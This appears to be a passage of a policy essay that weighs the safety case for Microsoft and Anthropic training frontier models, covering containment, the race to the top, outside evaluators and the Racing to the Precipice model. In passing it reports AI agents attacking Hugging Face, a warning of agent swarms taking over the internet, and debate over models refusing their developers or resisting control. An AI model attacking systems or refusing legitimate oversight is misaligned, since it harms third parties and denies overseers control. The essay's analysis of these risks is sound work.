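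*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 10 October 2026) proposes that companies treat AI models as they treat employees with access to sensitive systems. Such employees can cause harm without malice, by making a mistake or falling under someone else's influence, so companies check their identities, limit their access and keep records of what they do. Nadella wants the same controls on models, placed outside the model so that it cannot tamper with them. He explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" to start with containment.

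This plan is practical and puts containment first, as Suleyman does. It also weakens the case for Microsoft to build frontier models. Nadella intends the controls to work with models from any developer, closed or open, so Microsoft could design and sell them while using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that a model provider's assurances do not relieve its customers of responsibility. If customers should not rely on a provider's word, that includes Microsoft's word about its own models, so the care premise needs evidence that outsiders can check.

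Nadella's plan would do less about models whose developers or users do not want the controls. Microsoft can restrict an agent inside a customer's network, but it cannot restrict an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once a criminal runs it elsewhere. In a December interview, Suleyman said that a frontier model stripped of its safeguards might come close to a leading state in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to IT之家's Chinese report *别把 AI 当人*. He wants a technical regulator to test open-weight models before their release.

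### Competition with China

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued before the US Senate's commerce committee in May 2025 that the race between the United States and China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. He wanted American companies to be able to sell AI abroad quickly and widely, before customers there came to rely on Chinese suppliers.

Smith's argument differs from the responsible-incumbent argument because it is about the adoption of AI rather than its development. Microsoft can compete with Chinese suppliers in Kenya or Indonesia by selling access to OpenAI's models through its data centres, so Smith's argument does not require it to build its own frontier model. His argument also does not depend on Chinese developers being careless. An American official who wanted the United States to lead a profitable industry would have the same reason to agree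 with him even if China's laboratories were the safest in the world.

The argument could be extended to safety. If most countries used American AI, American safety standards might spread with it, and foreign governments might listen more closely to the country that supplied their systems. That would support the influence premise, but the influence would come through sales and data centres, which Microsoft already had before it trained its own large models.

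Suleyman's remark that acceleration is critical for the West comes closer to the replacement premise, because it concerns the speed of development. But he would still have to show that Microsoft's models affect the West's lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are ahead of Microsoft, so its training programme affects that lead only if it overtakes them or makes them go faster, and the calculation counts making them go faster as a harm.

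Smith's position is compatible with strict regulation. In October 2026 he called for stricter rules on AI, according to Взгляд's *Директор Microsoft Сулейман призвал остановить разработку неуправляемого ИИ* (2026), a Russian report. Suleyman had told CNBC the month before that regulation "is not a nasty, dangerous word", Financial Express reported. He was more guarded about agreements between companies, and declined to tell Herrera in September whether Microsoft was part of a coming safety pact among laboratories.

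### "If we can't align it, we should not build it"

Suleyman made his most categorical statement about stopping AI development to Axios in early December 2026. "If we can't align it, we should not build it," he said, adding that "we should stop entirely" in that case because the goal is to improve human wellbeing. International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) presents this as advice to companies in general. According to Прайм's *Глава Microsoft призвал прекратить разработку систем ИИ* (2026), he also called for tighter limits on models and slower development, arguing that any model able to act freely could harm humanity.

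Suleyman's "we" could mean the whole industry or Microsoft alone. If he meant the whole industry, his rule is compatible with the responsible-incumbent argument, because no careless developer gains when everyone stops. If he meant Microsoft alone, he departed from that argument, as Amodei did with his own promise to stop. Microsoft would then have to give up a system with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it expected a rival to build one with a 30 per cent chance.

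The rule also raises the question of why Microsoft is building now, since Suleyman admitted a year earlier that he knew of no reassuring answer on containment and alignment. He can reply that the rule applies to systems, and that today's systems are still controllable enough to build. The difficulty is recognising when that stops being true. According to IT之家, he acknowledged in the same December interview that AI had begun to improve AI and that agents already help develop Microsoft's models. Microsoft may therefore be approaching the systems that worry him most in small steps, none of which looks like a reason to stop.

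IT之家 reports that Suleyman opposes letting a model's developer be the only judge of its safety. An outside judge would make his rule much stronger, because a company that has spent billions on a model has a strong incentive to believe it is under control.

### Which premises Microsoft argues for

| Premise | Closest statement from Microsoft's leaders | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming anyway | Suleyman writes of a "coming wave" that every laboratory and government will have to contain | Implied, though he leaves open a path away from superintelligence |
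| A less careful developer would take Microsoft's place | Suleyman says that less safe models may develop faster | Hinted at, with no claim that Microsoft's absence would help them |
| Microsoft is more careful and will stay so | The code of conduct, the willingness to give up capability and the promises to stop | Asserted, but with little comparison to rivals |
| Only a frontier developer can do useful safety research and change what others do | Suleyman published his essay to "start a process" with others in the field | Implied, and most strongly in a book that predates his time at Microsoft |
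| No other course would do better | None | Unargued |

Supporters of Microsoft could fill the gaps in its argument by saying, for instance, that its models will reach so many office workers that its standards will become the industry's. But this would be their argument, not Microsoft's, and they would have to explain why the company could not set the same standards for the models it buys.

The safety case for Microsoft training its own frontier models depends on the unargued premise that another frontier model would improve safety more than the company's other options could. This is the hardest premise for Microsoft to defend, because its other options are unusually good. It has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and runs the data centres and office software through which many businesses use AI. It could insist on Nadella's controls for every model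 it hosts and lobby for the regulator that Suleyman wants. Microsoft's decision to train its own models is explained by its pursuit of self-sufficiency.

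## Anthropic's race to the top, and how Microsoft's case differs

Microsoft's leaders mostly leave the influence premise unstated. Anthropic has defended it publicly since 2023, arguing that a careful company at the frontier can change how its rivals behave and that much of the most important safety research needs frontier models. These two claims need separate evidence, because a company could make discoveries that no rival uses, or set a good example without discovering anything.

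### A calculated bet

The reasoning starts with Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*. Anthropic expected AI progress to continue because training models with more computing power predictably improved them. It said that it might prefer a transition to powerful AI that lasted centuries rather than years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected. It also said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that races between companies or nations could lead them to deploy untrustworthy AI.

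Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for three scenarios. In an optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient and Anthropic's work matters less. In an intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic's main contribution is to find and spread safe training methods. In a pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and warn the world so that institutions can stop dangerous systems from being built. Influence on rivals does the most good in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, rivals who copied Anthropic's methods would still build something dangerous, and they might feel safer doing it. Anthropic also warned that the pessimistic scenario could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems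 exist, so it may be hard to tell when to stop spreading methods and start warning the world.

The essay does not use the phrase "race to the top". Andy Matuschak, an independent software researcher, objected in his notes on the essay, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, that Anthropic never explained how its actions would affect other laboratories or why they would pay attention to its safety work. He also found nothing about the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, which he expected to push them all towards going faster.

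Anthropic has since given a shorter version of its case in *Claude's Constitution*, a long document dated January 2026 that describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI will arrive anyway, it would rather have developers who put safety first at the frontier than leave the field to those who care less about safety. This is nearly the whole responsible-incumbent argument in one sentence, though it includes the arrival of powerful AI only as a condition. Anthropic also refers to safety-focused laboratories in the plural, so the bet does not by itself favour Anthropic over another careful developer. The company wrote the document mainly for Claude and uses it in training, so it teaches Claude the justification for building Claude.

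In his September 2026 essay, Amodei weighed the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers against the danger of building it too fast, which he called reckless. His "middle way" is to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety.

### How a practice spreads from one company to another

In November, Amodei explained that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to get rivals to adopt them, and that it is not an attempt to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes unsafe AI. The calculation above counts the benefit of rivals adopting these practices in *i*, the amount by which a company makes its rivals safer. Amodei also claims that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, which is the comparison the calculation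 makes.

The mechanism starts when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. The companies that lost those candidates learn why, and adopt the practice themselves to lose fewer people. Amodei asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them for reasons of this kind, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and often implicit.

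Anthropic also tries to influence the industry without relying on recruiting. It publishes safety techniques that any company can adopt, and it shares analyses of risk with the public so that outsiders can oversee the industry better.

This answers Matuschak's question about why other laboratories would pay attention, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection. He does not name a practice or a company in the recruiting example, and he says only that rivals became interested, not that they adopted anything. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that it could mislead rivals. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a practice that played little part in their decision, and the rival may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. A rival that later found out, however, might drop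 the practice or keep only the part candidates can see.

The recruiting route also keeps candidates who care about safety out of rival companies, where they might have argued for the same practice. This loss matters more if staff pressure changes companies more than competition for staff does, and Amodei's anecdote cannot show which has more effect.

Competition can reward a company's safety practices only if outsiders can see them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Whatever its merits, Anthropic's restraint could hardly win customers or shame rivals while the model was unreleased, and it didn't lead other companies to hold back their models.

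Each step that fails reduces *i*. In the earlier example, *i* was 2 points. If fully adopting the careful company's practices makes a rival 4 points safer, then *i* is 2 only if there is an even chance that the winning rival has fully adopted them.

The race to the top has little influence on authoritarian governments, which can fund a laboratory whatever job candidates and customers think of its safety practices. To deal with them, Amodei relies on diplomacy and export controls. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei also cites authoritarian powers as a reason for building AI. Against them, Anthropic's case has to rest mainly on who builds powerful AI first, which is the kind of race that Amodei says he does not mean.

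### Safety frameworks since 2023

Anthropic's supporters often point to its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei noted in a 2025 newspaper article that both companies had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

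Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, according to Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. In April 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, that if AI safety is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast one". The order in which the companies published fits Amodei's mechanism, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind were probably the companies competing most directly with Anthropic for safety-minded researchers. It fits other explanations equally well. Those two companies already employed many people who worried about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI published only three months after Anthropic, so it may have been drafting its framework before Anthropic's came out.

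A promise to governments better explains Meta's timing. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published about a week before the Paris meeting. Anthropic may still deserve some of the credit, because officials find it easier to ask for something a company has already done. But in that case the practice spread because companies made a public promise to governments, rather than because they were losing recruits.

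It is harder to judge whether rivals copied the substance, partly because there was little of it to begin with. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) conceded that such commitments were often relatively vague and lacked extensive justification. He defended publishing them anyway, arguing that research mature enough to support a rigorous system could easily take decades, so companies should treat early frameworks as a minimum viable product, notice the problems and keep revising. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions.

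By Karnofsky's test, a framework that a company publishes to meet a deadline and then leaves alone is only a label. The frameworks differ in their detail and in how well companies follow them, but a common format lets rivals check one another. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic for relying on weak tests when it judged how far its models could automate AI research. Such pressure can improve the leader as well as the followers. It can also fail, because rivals that take their standard from Anthropic may lower theirs if Anthropic does, and Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026.

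Some of the improvement might have happened without anyone setting an example. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix it. His argument is most convincing for faults that users notice. The same pressure gives companies less reason to test for dangers that no customer has encountered, and those dangers are the main subject of the frameworks.

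### Outside evaluators in September 2026

The second case moved much faster. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. He named METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, as a possible evaluator. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Alberto reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced soon afterwards that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in.

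Altman was under other pressures besides Amodei's example. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company urgently needed to reassure people. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, which brought safety concerns to a wide audience. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express, which suggests that OpenAI was already moving in that direction. Commercial motives were possible too, since some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. It is therefore hard to say how much of OpenAI's promise was due to Anthropic. But the two promises were similar and came close together, which suggests that Amodei's essay affected at least the form and timing.

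By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had endorsed the idea. Amodei notes that the voluntary accord leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September advocated similar steps across the industry. On paper, one company's practice had become an industry standard within weeks.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for making the commitment and for letting evaluators in, but he reports that neither appears to be giving them full employee-like access. Companies have intellectual property to protect, and such access is expensive and annoying. If he is right, both companies fell short for similar reasons. OpenAI did not weaken Anthropic's practice, because Anthropic had not set an example of full access for it to copy.

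### Competition and a legal floor

Amodei has argued that when a company does well on safety without becoming less competitive, others have an incentive to do the same. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground. His September plan reflects this difference. Anthropic could commit to evaluators on its own, but Amodei says that limiting the pace of progress requires coordination across the industry, some forms of which would need government support. Common Dreams reported that he encouraged other companies in November to copy Anthropic's voluntary steps, including a delay to its next model. If safety depends mostly on slowing down, the race to the top will work least well for the most important safety measure.

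Adler's objection is broader. He accepts that competition can improve safety, and gives the example of a chatbot maker rushing to fix a model that has upset its customers. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. That would require getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough, which he calls the adoption problem. He proposes pairing the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", through rules that hold even for companies that don't care about their reputation.

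Suppose that any developer's AI could cause a catastrophe, whoever finishes first. Three developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and a fourth, more careless developer has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 42 per cent. If the first three adopt practices that halve their own risk, the total falls to about 31 per cent. If the fourth then does the same, it falls to about 23 per cent. Converting the one reluctant company would reduce the total risk nearly as much as converting the three willing ones, but competition for safety-minded recruits is least likely to influence a company that has never wanted them.

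Anthropic's leaders largely agree. In his 2025 article, Amodei wrote that companies' incentive to be open might change as models become more powerful, so law might have to require the disclosures that Anthropic and some rivals were making voluntarily. The following September he argued that legislation takes time and AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together while lawmakers work. On this view, the race to the top is a stopgap and a way to test rules before governments impose them.

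The remaining disagreement is about how much a stopgap can do in the time available. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Meta's 17 months would be too long for that. OpenAI's response over evaluators would be quick enough if its evaluators got access soon and found the right problems.

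Companies can also meet a legal minimum in name but not in substance. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He also doubts that a government could write requirements for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He still supports the legislation but thinks it needs enforcement that nobody has yet worked out.

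### The race that comes with it

Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

Mowshowitz builds on these two admissions when he objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races. If Anthropic can pursue a race to the top from second place, it doesn't need to be ahead to get much of the benefit.

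The concession in the footnote is not enough for Mowshowitz's argument, because Amodei could say that the lost influence is large. The earlier calculation can be used to estimate how large it would have to be. Suppose being in front raises *i* from 1.5 points to 2 and leaves everything else the same. With *p* at 20 per cent, the extra influence lowers the total risk by 0.4 points. At the earlier illustrative rate of 10 points for two years, a lead that brings critical models forward by about a month would cancel that gain. Leading might also raise *p*, which would add to its benefits, but Amodei's case for the race to the top does not depend on getting there first. Influence alone would justify leading only if the gap in influence between first and second place were much bigger than in this example, or if Anthropic had very little effect on the speed of the field.

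He replies by citing Anthropic's record. He writes that the company has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to serve its mission, and that its record validates the overall strategy. Anthropic also said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times events force its decisions in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

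Anthropic has given up revenue, which shows that it cares about something besides money. This is weaker evidence that its presence has made the industry safer, since that depends on what rivals would have done without it. Keeping capabilities research secret helps only partly, because rivals can learn from a released model that a new level of performance is possible and hurry to match it.

Mowshowitz also questions the assumption behind the strategy. He says Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because otherwise the race to the top would not be justified. Mowshowitz thinks this is largely true for today's systems, but that Amodei asserts it without argument for superintelligence. Anthropic left the same question open in 2023 with its three scenarios. Someone who thinks the intermediate scenario is likely can accept a good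 deal of extra speed in return for better practices, while someone who expects the pessimistic scenario cannot.

### Why safety research might need frontier models

The research claim could be true even if no rival ever copied anything. In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons for studying the largest models:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers can make little progress on those problems without such systems.
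- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were debate and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from feedback that an AI gives by reference to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, since the models that worry them are future ones.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

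Anthropic added that ordinary access through a company's interface is not enough, because interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and some forms of further training require access to its internal workings. It also argued that research alone is not enough, because somebody has to build an organisation that can quickly put the latest findings into real systems.

These reasons support access to frontier models more directly than they support building them. Safety researchers could use a rival's model if the rival gave them enough access. Embedded evaluators are a step in that direction, and Anthropic's own offer to host them implies that outsiders can do useful work inside another company. But Mowshowitz's report that evaluators are not getting full access strengthens Anthropic's case for building its own models. If even companies that have promised openness hold back for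 fear of losing their secrets, a safety researcher may need to work for the company that owns the model. Researchers can also inspect and retrain open-weight models freely, though findings from a weaker open model might not apply to the strongest closed one.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This supports Anthropic's earlier argument that researchers needed stronger models, but it weakens that argument as a reason to build stronger ones now, since researchers already have enough material to study for some time. Amodei comes close to this conclusion when he asks for an extra year or two before models reach critical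 levels. On this reasoning, Anthropic's researchers need to stay near the current frontier but have less need to push it forward.

Research alone does not explain why Anthropic sells Claude to the public. The company trained its first Claude for research and could in principle have continued that way. In its constitution, Anthropic says commercial success is "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Its research and the race to the top therefore both depend on the business. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, but must not let excessive caution leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act and gave no rule for striking the balance.

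### Two routes to safety

A race to the top assumes that companies agree on what counts as better practice. In September 2026, Microsoft's head of AI argued that Anthropic was leading in the wrong direction. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) went further than his remark to Reuters that a claim to welfare would make Claude harder to control, and wrote that controlling an AI that believes it has rights "may well be impossible". *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also objected to the part of the constitution in which Anthropic says that Claude should feel free to refuse to help the company, as a "conscientious objector" would. He still wants companies to study whether AI could be conscious, but to assess the question separately and publish the results for review, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns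 Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*.

Anthropic did not respond when the New York Times asked for comment, according to Metz (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike*. But it had already explained in its constitution why it prefers good judgment to strict rules. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get round, but it worries about what else a model learns from them. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did the person no good, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first, and that trait could affect its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic would have the same reason to doubt a code like Microsoft's, to the extent that Microsoft trained its models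 on the rules without the reasons for them.

The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests, since both companies want people to be able to correct and stop their models. Besides setting absolute prohibitions, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical views, in case training has given it bad values without anyone noticing. The companies disagree on whether a model that Anthropic has encouraged to reflect on its own nature will keep accepting human control. Nobody has tested this on a system more capable than people.

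The dispute complicates Amodei's mechanism. Microsoft's code serves the same purpose as Anthropic's constitution, but Microsoft based it partly on the opposite view of what a model should believe about itself. Rivals that copied Anthropic would spread its mistake if Suleyman is right, while those that copied Microsoft would get models that follow rules but generalise badly if Anthropic is right. Having two approaches lowers the chance that every developer makes the same error, a benefit of Microsoft's entry that neither company has emphasised.

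| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Feared replacement | Less careful developers and authoritarian powers | Less safe models in general, with no particular company named |
| How being at the frontier makes AI safer | Research on its own frontier models, and rivals that copy its practices | A demonstration that limited, controllable AI works and sells |
| What would make it stop | Coming to believe that nobody can build AI safely | A system that it cannot align or that could escape control |
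| What it asks of governments | Compulsory risk assessments and safety tests, and limits on pace | Stricter rules, and a technical regulator to test open-weight models |
| Part that business plays | Revenue pays for research and buys influence | Self-sufficiency and lower costs, largely separate from safety |

Amodei would stop if he changed his mind about AI as a whole, while Suleyman's condition for stopping is about particular systems. That is easier to apply because a company can test a particular model. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Suleyman's promise has a similar weakness, because he has not said which test result would count as a failure to align a system.

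The companies' requests to government are more alike than their philosophies. Anthropic admits in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its proposals for dealing with a loss of control over AI are less developed than some of its others. The promising directions it lists include the ability to detect AI systems that act outside their developers' control, and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. Suleyman says this kind of containment has to come first.

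In Microsoft's case, the business reasons are mostly about cost and independence. According to Constantin, Suleyman said in June 2026 that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models. Anthropic instead makes revenue a step in its safety argument, so almost any profitable decision can look like a contribution to the mission. The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where money and safety conflicted. Anthropic would make its argument easier to check if it published what each of its choices in those cases cost.

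## Would a less careful company or a rival state take the place?

Microsoft's case and Anthropic's both depend on what would happen if the company left the frontier, which nobody can observe. The replacement premise is a prediction about this, and it usually merges three separate claims: someone else will eventually build powerful AI, they will do so about as soon as the company would have, and they will be less careful.

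The claim that someone else would eventually build the same technology is the easiest to accept, but it supports the argument least. A company could accept it and still leave the field, because a later date would give safety researchers and legislators more time. When Amodei calls the transition inevitable, he leaves the date open.

Whether another developer would have made the same advances as soon has depended on the year. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, in work Amodei helped lead, no rival was close behind. Google fully committed to large language models only after ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022. If OpenAI's researchers had refused to scale up their models, the field might have moved more slowly for years. This fits Karnofsky's view that staying away would have made more difference ten years earlier, but a company that quit in 2026 would be leaving a much more crowded field.

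### How long a leader's place would stay empty

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

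Leads are small as well as brief. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a one-point lead amounts to less than a month of progress.

These figures overstate the turnover among companies, because a model can lose first place to its own maker's next model. They also cover only released models, and a developer may have a much better one that it hasn't released. Even so, they are good evidence that if the leading company quit, another would soon take its place. If Anthropic had closed in June, OpenAI would already have had a model almost as capable.

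A leader's exit could still delay powerful AI. Suppose that powerful AI is two years away, and that the exit slows the whole field by a tenth because rivals feel less pressure and have one less company to learn from. Powerful AI would then arrive about 2.7 months later. At the earlier illustrative rate, where a two-year delay removes 10 points of risk, this would remove about 1.1 points. If the exit delayed the field by only the seven weeks that a typical leader stays ahead, it would remove about 0.7. Both figures are well below the 3 points that the careful company in the example removed by sometimes winning. But a company only slightly safer than its rivals might remove less than a point by winning, and the effect of the delay could then determine whether it should stay.

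Rivals would probably make up some of the lost speed by hiring the departing company's researchers and renting its computing power. How much is a guess, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect of a smaller act of restraint. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. At the illustrative rate, a delay of two or three days would be worth about 0.03 points, compared with half a point for a full six weeks.

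Amodei has also committed Anthropic to an experimental waiting period of 14 days, during which it will not use a new model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that what a company stops doing matters more than how long it stops. A company that left frontier AI altogether would stop all of its work there, so its exit should delay automation more than either measure.

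Microsoft trails the leading developers, so frontier AI would continue without it even if nobody took its place. It would also still own data centres that could run other developers' models. If it stopped training its own models and sold the spare computing to OpenAI or Anthropic, its exit might even speed them up. Others would therefore very likely build powerful AI just as soon without Microsoft. For the same reason, its exit would not give a careless developer a new opening.

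The remaining claim, that the replacement would be less careful, depends on which company would take the place. If Anthropic left, OpenAI and Google would be best placed to gain. Both have safety frameworks, and OpenAI has promised to admit outside evaluators. Some of Anthropic's researchers would probably join them and might improve their practices. xAI or Meta might also gain, but they are further behind. To show that its exit would be dangerous, Anthropic would have to show that it is much safer than its closest rivals, not just safer than the worst company in the industry.

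### Racing to the Precipice

If an extra competitor makes everyone less careful, a company's exit could reduce the danger even if advanced AI arrives at almost the same time. The model of this effect mentioned earlier comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report later published in a journal.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds, so the danger depends only on the winner's precautions. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 2, the range of skill is twice as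 wide as the advantage a team could get by dropping every precaution.

The model also includes a measure of how much the teams mind losing, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

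Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its score by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than seeing a rival win, because an AI succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The team therefore gains *se*ε/μ. But with *n* equal teams it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and each of those wins is now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

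*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

With five teams, an *e* of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If one team leaves and nobody replaces it, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If an identical team replaces it, both figures stay the same.

In this model, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues, with μ again set to 2.

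| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the danger in every column, except that adding teams lowers it at much higher values of μ when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

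Frontier developers can see roughly how capable their rivals are, so the last column is closest to their situation. Here the top team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team could catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. But letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5, which is the same on average, so it has no reason to cut. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by undercutting it.

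The order of the teams therefore matters. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.0, and *e* is 1. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the leader leaves, the second team has a lead of 0.4 over the third and the chance falls to 60 per cent. If the third team leaves instead, the chance stays at 90 per cent. On these assumptions, a company in Microsoft's position would neither help nor harm by leaving, while a close contender could help a lot. But where the staff go can matter more than whether the company leaves. If the departing leader's staff joined the third team and raised its capability to 1.35, the new leader would be only 0.05 ahead and the chance would rise to 95 per cent.

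The percentages are too neat to be forecasts. They follow from the assumption that a team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate until it has no safety left. The model does not represent time, so it cannot show whether a team's exit would delay anything. Its teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another afterwards. It also leaves out accidents caused by the losing teams.

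The model's most serious omission, for the responsible-incumbent argument, is any difference in attitude between teams. They differ in skill, but none is more conscientious than another. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest giving teams different levels of enmity as a refinement, but the enmity term still raises a difficulty for the argument. A company that thinks a rival's success would be a calamity has a high *e*, which gives it more reason to cut its own precautions. A company that fears only its rival's accidents does not have this problem in the same way, because it would be content with a rival's safe success. Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments is about their success, so by the model's logic it should push Anthropic towards taking more risks.

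### Newer models of the race

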